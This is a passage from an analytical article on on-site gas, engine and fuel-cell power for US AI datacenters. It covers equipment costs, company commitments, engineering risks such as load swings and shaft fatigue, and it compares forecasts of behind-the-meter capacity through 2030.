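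Backup generators cost about $1 million per MW, or $1.4 billion for the example campus. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the generators add roughly one nine of reliability in practice. Going from two nines (99% uptime) to three (99.9%) prevents 79 hours of downtime a year. Those hours are worth around $100 million to a cloud company, so the generators would take more than a decade to pay for themselves. At $100 billion of annual revenue per GW, the same hours are worth $900 million, and the generators pay for themselves in about 19 months. The companies with the strongest reason to get power quickly therefore also have the strongest reason to avoid outages. They should still take the less reliable power if the alternative is a year's delay, since 99% uptime loses them less than four days of revenue a year.

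Tolerance of downtime can also favour the grid. Microsoft chose the site of its Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta for the reliable utility supply, and Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie described the site as "capable of achieving 4x9 availability at 3x9 cost". For the AI chips there, Microsoft left out on-site generators, backup batteries and duplicate power feeds. A company that accepts more downtime can therefore save money with either grid or on-site power. Accepting more downtime removes an obstacle to on-site power, but it isn't a reason to leave a good grid connection.

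### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Pandey and colleagues compared the main machines in December 2025. The table uses their figures, except for the fuel cell's start-up time, which comes from Eliahou Ontiveros's interview with Latitude Media. "Aeroderivative" turbines are adapted jet engines, while industrial turbines are designed for use on the ground.

| Machine | Wait for delivery | Installation | Cost per kW | Fuel efficiency | Cold start |
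|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | Good at full load, worse below it | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 12–36 months | Weeks | $1,500–1,800 | Lower than aeroderivative | About 20 minutes |
| Reciprocating engine | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger engines | $1,700–2,000 | Better than turbines at 50–80% load | About 10 minutes |
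| Fuel cell | Shorter queue than turbines | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 | About 49–57% | About two days |

Once a datacenter connects to the grid, it can keep its on-site generators as backup only if they start quickly. Aeroderivative turbines and engines start quickly enough, though batteries have to power the datacenter for the first few minutes. Fuel cells run very hot and take days to warm up, so Eliahou Ontiveros considers them a poor choice for bridge power, which is used until the grid connection is ready. Their buyers either stay off-grid or move them to another site when the connection comes.

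Large combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, but they take about two years to build after the turbines arrive. Engines are easier to get, and a plant that uses them loses less power when one fails. But a large plant needs many engines, which means frequent maintenance. A 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need about 40 minor services every week.

The delivery times for turbines are already out of date. By September 2026, the earliest new factory slots were after 2030 because utilities want the same machines. Datacenter orders had shifted heavily towards engines. Pandey and colleagues observed that the supplier who can deliver soonest tends to win the order, regardless of most other specifications. In late September, Kodiak Gas Services (2026) agreed to supply a West Texas datacenter with 76 MW from about 40 engines, with deployment starting in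 the fourth quarter and revenue in early 2027. Kodiak could deliver this quickly because it already had suitable machines in its fleet, but that won't help a customer who wants a gigawatt.

At these prices, the engines at OpenAI's Shackelford campus would cost $2.8 to 3.3 billion per GW of IT capacity, and the fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter $5.7 to 7.5 billion. SemiAnalysis's $5 billion figure falls between these ranges, so it looks reasonable as an average but low for fuel cells.

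### Which companies have committed

xAI is the furthest along. Its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, with a capacity of more than 1.2 GW. Elon Musk wants SpaceX to add 6 to 8 GW of computing in 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects it to have about 10 GW by the end of that year, relying heavily on on-site gas. SpaceX still has to find sites for much of this. If it succeeded, it could by itself use up most of the 13 GW that Cleanview allows for all US behind-the-meter projects by then.

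Meta was the first of the four big hyperscalers to adopt on-site power at scale. In Ohio, Meta and the pipeline company Williams put together a 200 MW plant from 306 MW of mismatched turbines and engines, apparently taking whatever they could get in time. Holbrook and colleagues report that Meta and Anthropic have each signed for 300 to 500 MW from Enchanted Rock (ERock), which builds plants out of 0.5 MW engines. On December 3, Proctor (2026), in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*, reported an agreement of about that size, which may be one of the same deals.

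OpenAI depends on power generated on site through Oracle, which supplies its computing. The Shackelford campus and the delayed Project Jupiter together account for more than $150 billion of OpenAI's contracted spending with Oracle. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected Shackelford to start operating very soon.

Anthropic started later than others, but went from an insignificant buyer of behind-the-meter gas power in June to one of the largest by October, according to Thomas (2026) in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. Its biggest known site, in Hubbard, near Waco, Texas, has a planned 1.6 GW gas plant. Anthropic lacks the investment-grade credit rating that lenders want, so Google agreed to guarantee its leases and power purchases there, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan*.

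Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* (2026) describes a possible Texas project with a 710 MW gas plant. Anthropic and its partners agreed to follow new guidelines from Governor Greg Abbott, who said datacenter companies have "got to bring their own money, their own power". So for some buyers, on-site power is also a way to get political permission to build.

Google's commitments are more varied. Besides the off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, it plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming alongside more than 1 GW of large turbines. Latitude Media's *Google and Intersect to build first post-acquisition project in Texas* describes a datacenter with its own wind, solar and batteries, where gas will meet less than half of demand.

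In July, Eliahou Ontiveros said Amazon and Google had avoided on-site power the most, because they had put down deposits with utilities all over the country. In August, Amazon confirmed its first off-grid campus, at GW Ranch in West Texas. The site's permit allows up to 7.65 GW of turbines, with a nominal output of 5 GW (Thomas 2026, in *Scoop*). Amazon said it had designed the campus to switch to grid power when a connection becomes available. Workers were clearing land in July, so very little of that capacity is likely to be running in 2028.

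Microsoft has signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter nameplate capacity in 2026, by SemiAnalysis's count. More than half is at Pecos, Texas. Orrick's *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026) describes a 20-year agreement for a Chevron subsidiary to supply a 2 GW campus there. Microsoft says in The Energy Mag's *Microsoft to Build 2GW AI Data Center Campus in West Texas* (2026) that it is paying for the new power generation, and the gas plant will run behind the meter at launch.

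A 20-year contract is a much bigger commitment than short-term bridge power, but it is little evidence of how much power will be available by 2028. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) spreads the company's investment in Pecos over five to seven years. Baxtel, a datacenter directory, reports that crews were still grading the site in October 2026. It also reports that Chevron said in November that first power was on track for 2028, with expansions planned through 2031.

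## Whether an isolated power plant can run an AI datacenter

Tim Hade and Jigar Shah, two veterans of the clean-energy business, think many of these buyers are making a mistake. They rejected SemiAnalysis's forecast on a mid-2026 podcast, transcribed in Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. They think the grid could take far more datacenters if customers cut their consumption at peak times. They also doubt that a power plant without a grid connection can run an AI datacenter reliably for years. This doubt applies to bridge plants as well as permanent islands, because a bridge plant often has no grid backup until it is connected.

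### The sceptics' case

Hade expects off-grid datacenters to add "a handful of gigawatts" over the next three to five years. His best case is about 10 GW, with very little of it running by 2028. He thinks the turbines and the building are the easy part, and attributes 80% of the difficulty to the electrical equipment between them, which few people know how to design. He expects a few experienced teams to do very well, including those at Intersect, Crusoe and his own former company, Scale, but he calls any off-grid datacenter project "a science experiment". By his count, nobody was running an off-grid datacenter of 500 MW or more in mid-2026, and only xAI's Colossus had ever done so.

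Shah describes a series of unpleasant discoveries. A developer plans to use ordinary gas generators, then learns that the site needs 50% more of them, a crew to maintain them, batteries to buffer them, and supercapacitors to protect the batteries. Each fix, he says, adds another $10 per MWh. Roberts (2026), in *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, recorded his most specific claims:

- AI training makes a datacenter's load swing between 20% and 80% of its maximum five times a minute.
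- Generator shafts that should last seven years last 10 months.
- Lithium-ion batteries that absorb these swings stop working after five or six months.
- Owners install 50% extra capacity so that a third of the turbines can be broken at any time.

Both men have a commercial interest in the alternatives. Hade is a senior vice president at Voltus, which combines many customers' batteries and flexible demand into a resource for the grid. In June 2026 Voltus bought the company he had co-founded to develop battery projects. Shah co-manages Multiplier, which advises clean-energy startups on financing and on selling themselves. He used to run the federal loan office that, by his account, funded America's new battery factories. SemiAnalysis sells research to generator makers.

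Some of the disagreement arises because Hade took the forecast to mean 40 GW of off-grid datacenters within 18 months. SemiAnalysis had forecast behind-the-meter power, mostly for use until a grid connection is available, by the end of 2028, which was then about 30 months away.

Hade also says an off-grid project takes 36 to 48 months to build at best, since some electrical equipment takes 200 weeks to arrive. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, who works for the engineering firm Black & Veatch, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) think a first off-grid phase could take about 24 months. Much of the gap comes from main substation transformers, which they say take 36 to 52 months to arrive. The site doesn't need these until it connects to the grid, because it can distribute its own power at medium voltage before then. But their design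 serves about 300 MW, and a gigawatt site may need high-voltage equipment from the start.

### Load swings and inertia

When a company trains an AI model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand repeatedly rises and falls. Ghosh and colleagues describe dips of a few milliseconds, pauses of several seconds when the network has trouble, and a collapse in demand when a long training run ends with no other work waiting. Demand is steadier when the chips are serving users, running at 90 to 100% of capacity in business hours and falling to about half before dawn.

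Shah's range of 20% to 80% is on the high side for a continuous swing. In *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) say demand can jump by up to 70% of a datacenter's rating when a training cycle starts, but they assume about 25% for the swings that follow. Ghosh and colleagues simulate a 300 MW site whose demand moves between 200 and 300 MW, which is still a large swing for a small power plant.

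In a turbine generator, the shaft's speed sets the frequency of the electricity, which should stay close to 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in the US. When demand drops, the turbine keeps burning fuel at the old rate for a moment, and the surplus energy speeds up the shaft. Heavy machines change speed more slowly. This resistance is inertia, and engineers measure it with a constant, H: the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machine could supply its full output. Before any controls react, the frequency changes at this rate:

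change in Hz per second = 60 × power surplus ÷ (2 × H × total rating of the spinning machines)

With an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a reasonable assumption for turbine generators, a 100 MW drop in demand at an isolated plant with eight 40 MW turbines makes the frequency start rising at 2.3 Hz per second. On a large grid with 50,000 MW of spinning machines, the same drop raises it at 0.015 Hz per second, which leaves plenty of time to reduce the fuel.

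Ghosh and colleagues simulated this eight-turbine island and found that its frequency reached 61.5 Hz. That is 1.5 Hz above normal, the limit beyond which Hossain and colleagues expect the turbine's blades to vibrate harmfully. Adding two turbines reduced the swings, but Ghosh and colleagues still advise against running AI training on turbines alone. Their result is close to a worst case because they scaled up the power use of a single Nvidia machine, which assumes that power use rises and falls at the same time in every chip on the site.

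Engines handle changes in demand over seconds and minutes better than turbines do. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that a gas engine can change its output by more than 100% of its rating per minute, compared with 10 to 15% for a turbine. Turbines also have trouble at low output. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the low-pollution burners in modern turbines work properly only above roughly half load, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that, emissions jump, and the plant could violate its air permit.

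### How pulses wear out a shaft

Faster swings in demand can damage a turbine even if its average speed hardly changes. A turbine and its generator are heavy masses joined by steel shafts, which twist slightly under load like stiff springs. Each assembly has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth most easily. If demand pulses at one of these frequencies, each pulse adds to the twisting left by earlier ones.

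This twisting dies down slowly, with time constants of 4 to 30 seconds according to Hossain and colleagues. At 20 Hz that is 80 to 600 cycles, so even small pulses can build up into a large twist. Steel can withstand stresses below a threshold called the endurance limit almost indefinitely. Above it, each cycle uses up part of the shaft's life, and at 20 Hz a shaft goes through 1.7 million cycles a day.

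Hossain and colleagues calculated that each of two large generators could safely take a power swing of only about 1% of its rating at the worst frequency. They then simulated twelve datacenters on one grid, each keeping within a limit that would have been safe for a single datacenter. Together they put 56 MW of oscillation on a generator that could safely take 19 MW, and a standard fatigue calculation showed that its shaft would break. Tesla, which sells large batteries that smooth such swings, paid for the study and employs two of its authors, but other researchers have found the same mechanism. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue*, a 2026 study of hydroelectric generators, found that electrical torque pulsing at the shaft's natural frequency of 17 Hz produced an even larger torque in the shaft.

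A grid spreads each swing in demand over many generators. In one of Hossain and colleagues' cases, the most exposed generator received 28% of a datacenter's swing, so the datacenter's demand could swing by 32 MW before that generator reached its 9 MW limit. An isolated plant's own generators have to absorb the whole swing. If the 1% limit held for the 1,200 MW turbine plant in the earlier example, the plant could tolerate a swing of about 12 MW at its worst frequency. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The comparison is rough because Hossain and colleagues modelled large grid-connected turbines, and small turbines and piston engines have different shafts.

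So Shah is right about the mechanism, but his figure of 10 months is unconfirmed. He didn't give a site, machine or number of failures. Holbrook and colleagues agree that such oscillations shorten shaft life but don't say how quickly, and Hossain and colleagues studied only simulated shafts. The figure is physically possible, since fatigue life can fall steeply once stress passes the endurance limit.

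Continued orders for generators are only weak evidence against Shah's claim that the machines fail within a year. One would expect buyers to notice the failures and stop ordering, but Shah argues that the owner of a $50 billion datacenter doesn't care about a $200 million problem.

A datacenter connected to the grid also needs to smooth its load. *DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERCOT has proposed limiting rapid variations in a large customer's demand to 10 MW from peak to trough. The utility on Long Island limits the faster variations to 3.5 MW, using a different measure. Hossain and colleagues complain that utilities haven't given solid reasons for their limits. But if the ERCOT rule takes effect, a 1,000 MW datacenter on the Texas grid will have to keep its rapid swings within 1% of its load. It would then need to buy much of the smoothing equipment that Shah counts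 as a cost of leaving the grid.

### Short circuits

An isolated site also has to supply its own fault current, the surge that flows when a wire touches the ground or another wire. Circuit breakers detect this surge and disconnect the damaged section so everything else can keep running. Holbrook and colleagues say engines and turbines deliver 5 to 10 times their rated current into a short circuit. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through power electronics that limit it to about 1.2 to 2 times the rated current. That may be too little to trip ordinary breakers, so a site powered only by these sources can fail to disconnect a short circuit.

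A datacenter's response to a fault can cause as much trouble as the fault itself. Ghosh and colleagues describe how, in Virginia in July 2024, a problem on one transmission line caused six brief voltage dips, and datacenters drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power. A large grid can survive losing that much demand. An isolated plant has practically no other customers, so if its datacenter switched to backup power, the generators would suddenly have almost nowhere to send their output.

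### What each device fixes

Most sites need a combination of methods to deal with these problems. The cheapest is software that keeps the chips' power draw from falling below a minimum and limits how quickly it changes. The table lists the main equipment.

| Equipment | What it does for an island | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Absorbs swings within about 0.1 seconds and covers the first minutes after a generator fails | Supply much fault current |
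| Supercapacitor | Absorbs or releases bursts of power within milliseconds | Store energy for long |
| Flywheel | Adds spinning mass and covers gaps of seconds | Replace a failed generator for long |
| Synchronous condenser | Supplies inertia and fault current | Generate power |

A synchronous condenser is essentially a generator without an engine. It spins freely, drawing a little power to keep going, and its momentum steadies the frequency. Some have a flywheel attached for extra mass.

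Batteries help only if their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the site, have the right controls. A "grid-following" inverter copies the frequency that other machines set, while a "grid-forming" inverter sets the frequency itself. When Ghosh and colleagues added 50 MW of grid-following batteries and solar to their turbines, the large swings persisted. With 200 MW of grid-forming batteries and solar beside four 40 MW turbines, voltage and frequency stayed within acceptable limits.

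This shows that the combination can be stable, but not that it can run a datacenter all night. Four such turbines supply at most 160 MW and the datacenter needs up to 300 MW, so the site would be short of power once the sun had set and the batteries were empty. A plant needs enough generators to meet the whole load, as well as batteries. Buyers seem to have learned this. Holbrook and colleagues quote the finance chief of Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, who said in July that battery power averages 50% of gas capacity across its datacenter clients.

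A response time of 0.1 seconds is also too slow for the fastest pulses, since a full cycle at 20 Hz takes 0.05 seconds. Supercapacitors are fast enough. Ghosh and colleagues warn that supercapacitors take three to five years to procure, but think few sites will need them if software smooths the chips' demand. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) tests another fast device, which combines power electronics with energy storage. In simulation, the device greatly reduced the shaft twisting caused by a 16 Hz swing in demand.

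Fuel cells depend more heavily on supercapacitors because the cells change output slowly. Holbrook and colleagues' industry contacts say Bloom Energy installs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation Holbrook and colleagues cite has 58 MW.

Shah's warning about battery wear depends on the size of the battery. If the swing he describes is accurate, demand at a 1,000 MW datacenter would alternate between 200 and 800 MW in a 12-second cycle. With the generators steady at 500 MW, the battery would supply 300 MW for six seconds and then absorb 300 MW for six seconds. It would discharge 0.5 MWh per cycle, which adds up to 3,600 MWh at 7,200 cycles a day.

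A 500 MW battery that stores one hour of output would go through the equivalent of 7.2 full charges a day. If its cells last 4,000 full charges, they would wear out in about 18 months. A four-hour battery of the same power would last about six years. Both figures are well above Shah's five or six months, and ordinary training swings are probably smaller than the one he describes. Still, a developer who buys a small battery might have to replace it well before the grid connection arrives.

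The cost of the fixes is unlikely to stop many projects. A campus with 1 GW of IT capacity uses about 12 million MWh a year, so each of Shah's additions of $10 per MWh costs about $120 million a year, or around 1% of what a cloud company would earn from renting out the chips.

### How much spare capacity a site needs

In *Build More, Wait Less*, an analysis for the energy research firm Enverus, Nevokshonoff estimates that a plant with large turbines needs about 1.5 times the capacity of the load it serves. A plant with small turbines, engines or fuel cells needs about 1.1 times for similar reliability, because it loses less power when one machine fails.

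A plant serving a 1,000 MW load could have three 500 MW units under the first option or 259 engines of 4.25 MW each under the second. The table assumes that each machine is available 95% of the time and that machines fail independently.

| | Three large units | 259 engines |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,500 MW | 1,101 MW |
| Capacity after one failure | 1,000 MW | 1,097 MW |
| Machines that can be out without a shortage | 1 | 23 |
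| Hours a year below 1,000 MW | 64 | 26 |
| Smallest possible shortage | 500 MW | 1 MW |

The engines do better despite having much less spare capacity, and their shortages are usually small enough to handle by slowing a few chips. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 95% availability. If each engine were available only 90% of the time, an average of 26 would be out, and the site would be short of power more than half the time. Machines that share a gas pipeline or a control system also don't fail independently, and spare engines don't help if the gas supply stops.

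Shah also arrives at 50% extra, but because Shah expects a third of the turbines to be broken. Nevokshonoff's large plant needs that much because its units are big.

OpenAI's Shackelford County campus falls between the two estimates. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the power supplier VoltaGrid received a permit on November 19, 2026 for 620 engines there, with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. With cooling, the campus's 1.4 GW of IT capacity should need 1,960 to 2,100 MW at peak, so the permit allows 23 to 32% extra. That is about twice the margin Pandey and colleagues estimated from the earlier 2.3 GW plan. VoltaGrid may not install every permitted engine, but the margin suggests that 10% seemed too little for a site without a grid connection.

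All these machines need servicing. Shah points out that US utilities took about 15 years to become good at maintaining the gas plants they built in the 1990s, and he doubts that technology companies have thought about maintenance at all. Holbrook and colleagues report that Caterpillar cites an overhaul of the upper part of the engine after 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. If each ran 8,000 hours a year, the 259 engines would need about two upper overhauls a week, in addition to routine servicing.

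Maintenance is steady work for a permanent crew, but it is predictable. A plant that supplies bridge power for five years would stop running before its first major overhaul. Some suppliers, including Bloom and ERock, maintain the equipment with their own staff, so the datacenter's owner doesn't have to learn how, though the suppliers still have to find and train those workers.

### The record so far

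Colossus 1 is the best-known test. xAI found it harder than expected to match gas turbines to the chips' demand, and installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in a first phase to deal with the oscillations. The site then moved to the grid. The case partly supports both sides, because the problem Shah describes was real but xAI ran the datacenter anyway. The site's uptime and the number of turbines that needed repair would settle the argument, but Holbrook and colleagues don't report them.

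Its successor, Colossus 2, is a doubtful counterexample to Hade's claim that no large off-grid datacenter exists. Epoch AI calls it the largest known AI datacenter, with 1,246 MW of IT capacity. Cooling would raise its power needs well above the roughly 1.2 GW of capacity that its Southaven power plant had in July. Unless xAI has since added more turbines, the site probably also draws on another source.

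Holbrook and colleagues reply to the "science experiment" charge by saying that 3 GW of datacenter IT capacity already runs on behind-the-meter power, but elsewhere in the same article they forecast 3 GW by the end of 2026. Neither version refutes Hade, because the total isn't limited to datacenters isolated from the grid. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power, according to Epoch AI.

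Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small datacenter in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 41 hours of downtime. That is good for a solar plant with recycled batteries, and it meets the 99% that Meta now accepts at many of its AI datacenters. But the site has the grid as backup, and Holbrook and colleagues don't say how often it was needed. The panels can also support only a few megawatts of computers around the clock, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable a gigawatt campus with gas engines would be.

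Shah adds that all major datacenter investors have refused to finance off-grid sites, because no independent engineer has confirmed that they work. That claim is too broad, since Anthropic's off-grid Hubbard campus is attracting lenders, though with a guarantee from Google.

Shackelford should be a much better test because of its size. Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start imminently, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates that the first building will start operating in August 2027, six months after the construction date in state filings, and the tenth in November 2028. Satellite images support the later date. On September 4, Epoch AI found five finished building shells and no computing power in use, and in November Thomas still described the campus as under construction. On Epoch AI's schedule, even the first building would have run for only about 16 months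 by the end of 2028. Developers who want similar plants running by then will have to order and build them before they know how well Shackelford's engines last.

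## What other forecasters expect

Most published forecasts fall between Hade's "handful of gigawatts" and SemiAnalysis's 40 GW. Research firms that track US datacenters tend to forecast 20 to 30 GW of behind-the-meter power by 2030, two years after SemiAnalysis's date. They disagree with SemiAnalysis mainly about how many datacenters companies will build.

### The forecasts

Enverus's forecast is the easiest to compare with SemiAnalysis's. Enverus expects behind-the-meter plants to serve 25.5 GW of demand from new US industrial sites between 2026 and 2030 (Haubert, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, August 11, 2026). Datacenters make up 22.5 GW of that, or about 36% of the datacenter capacity that Enverus expects the US to add in those years. Serving the full 25.5 GW takes 31.6 GW of generators, including spares. At the same ratio, the datacenters alone would need about 28 GW.

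S&P Global, a financial data company, reached a similar number in two ways. Its March forecast, described in Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), started from more than 130 GW of announced power projects for datacenters. S&P's analysts discounted these for missing permits, equipment orders and fuel contracts, and for unrealistic schedules, which left 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation by 2030. In June, S&P Global (2026) forecast that US datacenter capacity would grow from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW in 2030, and that behind-the-meter power would meet about a quarter of the new demand. A quarter of that growth is about 22 GW.

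S&P expects most of these sites to move to the grid eventually, partly because on-site power is more expensive. It estimates the full cost at $160 to 170 per MWh, at least twice a typical tariff for a large customer. The rough estimate given earlier, $81 to 126, was lower and left out maintenance. For a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity, the premium over grid power would be about $1 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of what a cloud company earns from renting out the chips.

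*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), published in July by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts 118 GW of US datacenter capacity by 2030 and 194 GW by 2035. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new datacenter demand in a year. If annual connections never exceed that, companies will have to build 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 for US capacity to reach 194 GW.

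BloombergNEF doesn't give a figure for on-site power in 2030, but we can estimate one by subtracting the grid's contribution from datacenter growth. Rabobank cites an earlier BloombergNEF estimate of about 48 GW of datacenters in 2025, so reaching 118 GW in 2030 means adding 70 GW. The grid would supply 50 GW of that, leaving 20 GW for on-site plants. The same calculation for 2035 gives 46 GW, close to BloombergNEF's own 48 GW, so the method seems sound. For the end of 2028, it gives only 4 GW if datacenter capacity grows by the same percentage each year, or 12 GW if it grows by the same number of gigawatts.

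Two other forecasts measure different things. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the range mentioned earlier, 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. APMdigest's *Onsite Generation Expected to Fully Power 27% of Data Center Facilities* reports a 2025 forecast from Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells and so has an interest in the answer. That forecast counts facilities, so a small server building counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

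| Forecaster and date | Method | Period | Behind-the-meter power | Problem in comparing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Datacenter demand minus grid headroom and new supply | By 2028 | 40 GW or more | Probably datacenter load, but unconfirmed |
| Enverus, August 2026 | Forecast of demand at new industrial sites | 2026–2030 | 22.5 GW of datacenter demand | Ends two years later |
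| Rabobank, citing S&P, March 2026 | Announced plants, discounted for risk | By 2030 | 22–32 GW of generation | Counts generators, including spares |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | Share of forecast datacenter growth | March 2026–2030 | About 22 GW (calculated) | Ends two years later |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Datacenter forecast minus 10 GW a year on the grid | By 2035 | 48 GW of gas plants | Conditional, and ends seven years later |
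| Cleanview, June 2026 | Project-by-project review | By end of 2027 | 5–13 GW | Ends a year earlier |
| Bloom Energy, 2025 | Industry report | By 2030 | 27% of facilities | Not in gigawatts |

Despite these mismatches, the forecasts clearly conflict. Enverus and S&P each expect a little over half of SemiAnalysis's 40 GW by 2030, two years after SemiAnalysis's date. If Enverus's 22.5 GW were added evenly through 2030, about 13.5 GW would be running by the end of 2028.

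### Total growth and the behind-the-meter share

Each forecast combines an estimate of how much datacenter capacity the US will add with an estimate of the share that will run on its own power. The table separates them for the five years to 2030. Enverus's total comes from dividing 22.5 GW by 36%. SemiAnalysis's figures add up the rows of the earlier year-by-year table, and assume that on-site plants supply everything the grid can't. (That table used steady percentage growth; growth in a straight line would give a total of about 262 GW.)

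| Forecaster | Datacenter additions | Behind-the-meter share | Behind-the-meter power | Left for the grid, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enverus | 62 GW | 36% | 22.5 GW | 8 GW |
| BloombergNEF | 70 GW | 29% | 20 GW | 10 GW |
| S&P Global | 89 GW | 25% | 22 GW | 14 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | 236 GW | 58–68% | 136–161 GW | 15–20 GW |

SemiAnalysis's total is 3.8 times Enverus's, but its behind-the-meter share is only 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. Applying Enverus's 36% share to SemiAnalysis's total gives 85 GW of behind-the-meter power by 2030, while applying SemiAnalysis's share to Enverus's total gives only 36 to 43 GW. SemiAnalysis's total and share are each roughly 2.5 times S&P's.

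But SemiAnalysis's high share depends mostly on its forecast of datacenter growth. SemiAnalysis is the most optimistic of the four about what the grid can supply, yet it expects so many datacenters that even 20 GW a year of new grid supply would cover only a minority of them. If the US added only the 62 GW of datacenters that Enverus expects over five years, SemiAnalysis's 75 to 100 GW of new grid supply would be enough for all of them. Some regions would still run short, and some developers would still build on-site plants to open sooner, but no national shortage would force them to.

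SemiAnalysis expects far more growth than the other forecasters cited here. Utility Dive's *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects about 125 GW of new US datacenter load over five years. The property company JLL expects roughly 100 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030.

Differences in what each firm counts could explain some of this. S&P's 62 GW for March 2026 is much higher than BloombergNEF's 48 GW for 2025, so the firms disagree about how much capacity already exists. SemiAnalysis's 84 GW would also be in line with the other forecasts if it were a running total, but that reading is unlikely for the reasons given earlier.

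### Requests for 1,066 GW

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that utilities and grid operators will commit to supplying about 28% of the 1,066 GW that US datacenter developers have requested, Techstrong IT reported in August. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, then build wherever they get the best terms or the quickest connection. Wood Mackenzie's estimate is the most quoted reason to doubt high growth forecasts.

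Customers drop many requests for power when utilities ask them for money. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) gives the example of Ohio Power, whose new tariff for large customers cut its pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The utility owner Exelon cut its datacenter queue by nearly 40% in July.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) treats Wood Mackenzie's 28% figure as proof that forecasters overestimated demand. The association represents factories that don't want to pay for an overbuilt grid, and it is right that the raw queue overstates demand. But 28% of the 1,066 GW queue is 298 GW, more than the 236 GW in SemiAnalysis's forecast. SemiAnalysis also discards most requests. It classes 311 GW of demand in Texas as "phantom", which leaves about 24% of the state's queue, a smaller share than Wood Mackenzie's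 national figure.

The finding is much weaker evidence about timing, because a utility can commit to a campus that takes years to reach full size. For example, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say Amazon's 1,200 MW datacenter beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant won't reach full capacity until 2032. So 298 GW of commitments is consistent with either 60 GW or 230 GW of new datacenters by 2030.

An earlier Wood Mackenzie analysis found that utility commitments to large customers had risen from 116 GW to more than 160 GW. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) reports that they had reached 303 GW by the first quarter of 2026. These totals include some customers other than datacenters, but they make it hard to argue that the growth is only speculative applications.

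### First-time developers and the supply of chips

BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a datacenter announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. It also found that experienced developers are announcing larger projects relative to those they have finished. The median ratio of a project's size to that of the largest project its developer had previously finished rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

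It warns that this may not lead to cancellations but does make it harder for projects to finish on time. For example, DataOne, a developer with no record of building datacenters in the US, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 at a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that about 25 MW was running in mid-December. They still called the pace very fast by industry standards. The building had gone up quickly, and they blamed the shortfall on late equipment and slow installation.

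BloombergNEF finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years on average to develop a datacenter, including 3 years before construction, while other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Construction therefore takes 2.3 to 2.7 years, so a datacenter due by the end of 2028 should have broken ground by about September 2026, and much of what will open by then should already be visible from above. Developers can go faster, as xAI has shown, and BloombergNEF says timelines are shortening. But the averages cast doubt on any forecast that relies on early-stage projects opening in 2028, the year SemiAnalysis starts to include them.

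BloombergNEF also made a second, higher scenario from a forecast of AI chip sales, ignoring every other limit on construction. In it, the US adds 207 GW of datacenter capacity between 2023 and 2033, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects to be built. The gap could close if companies replaced old chips sooner, sent more chips abroad or bought fewer of them, or if developers built faster than anyone has before.

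This scenario partly supports SemiAnalysis, since it suggests that power and construction, rather than chip supply, will limit datacenter growth. But SemiAnalysis forecasts 236 GW in five years, which is more than BloombergNEF's supposed upper bound for a period about twice as long. The scenario covers only AI servers while SemiAnalysis covers all datacenters, but AI accounts for most of the growth, so this can't explain the whole difference. Like SemiAnalysis, Bank of America built its forecast largely on its chip analysts' projections, but its total is about half as large, so starting from chips doesn't necessarily lead to a forecast as high as SemiAnalysis's. The firms must also disagree about how many chips companies will buy, how much power each chip will need, or how many will end up in the US.

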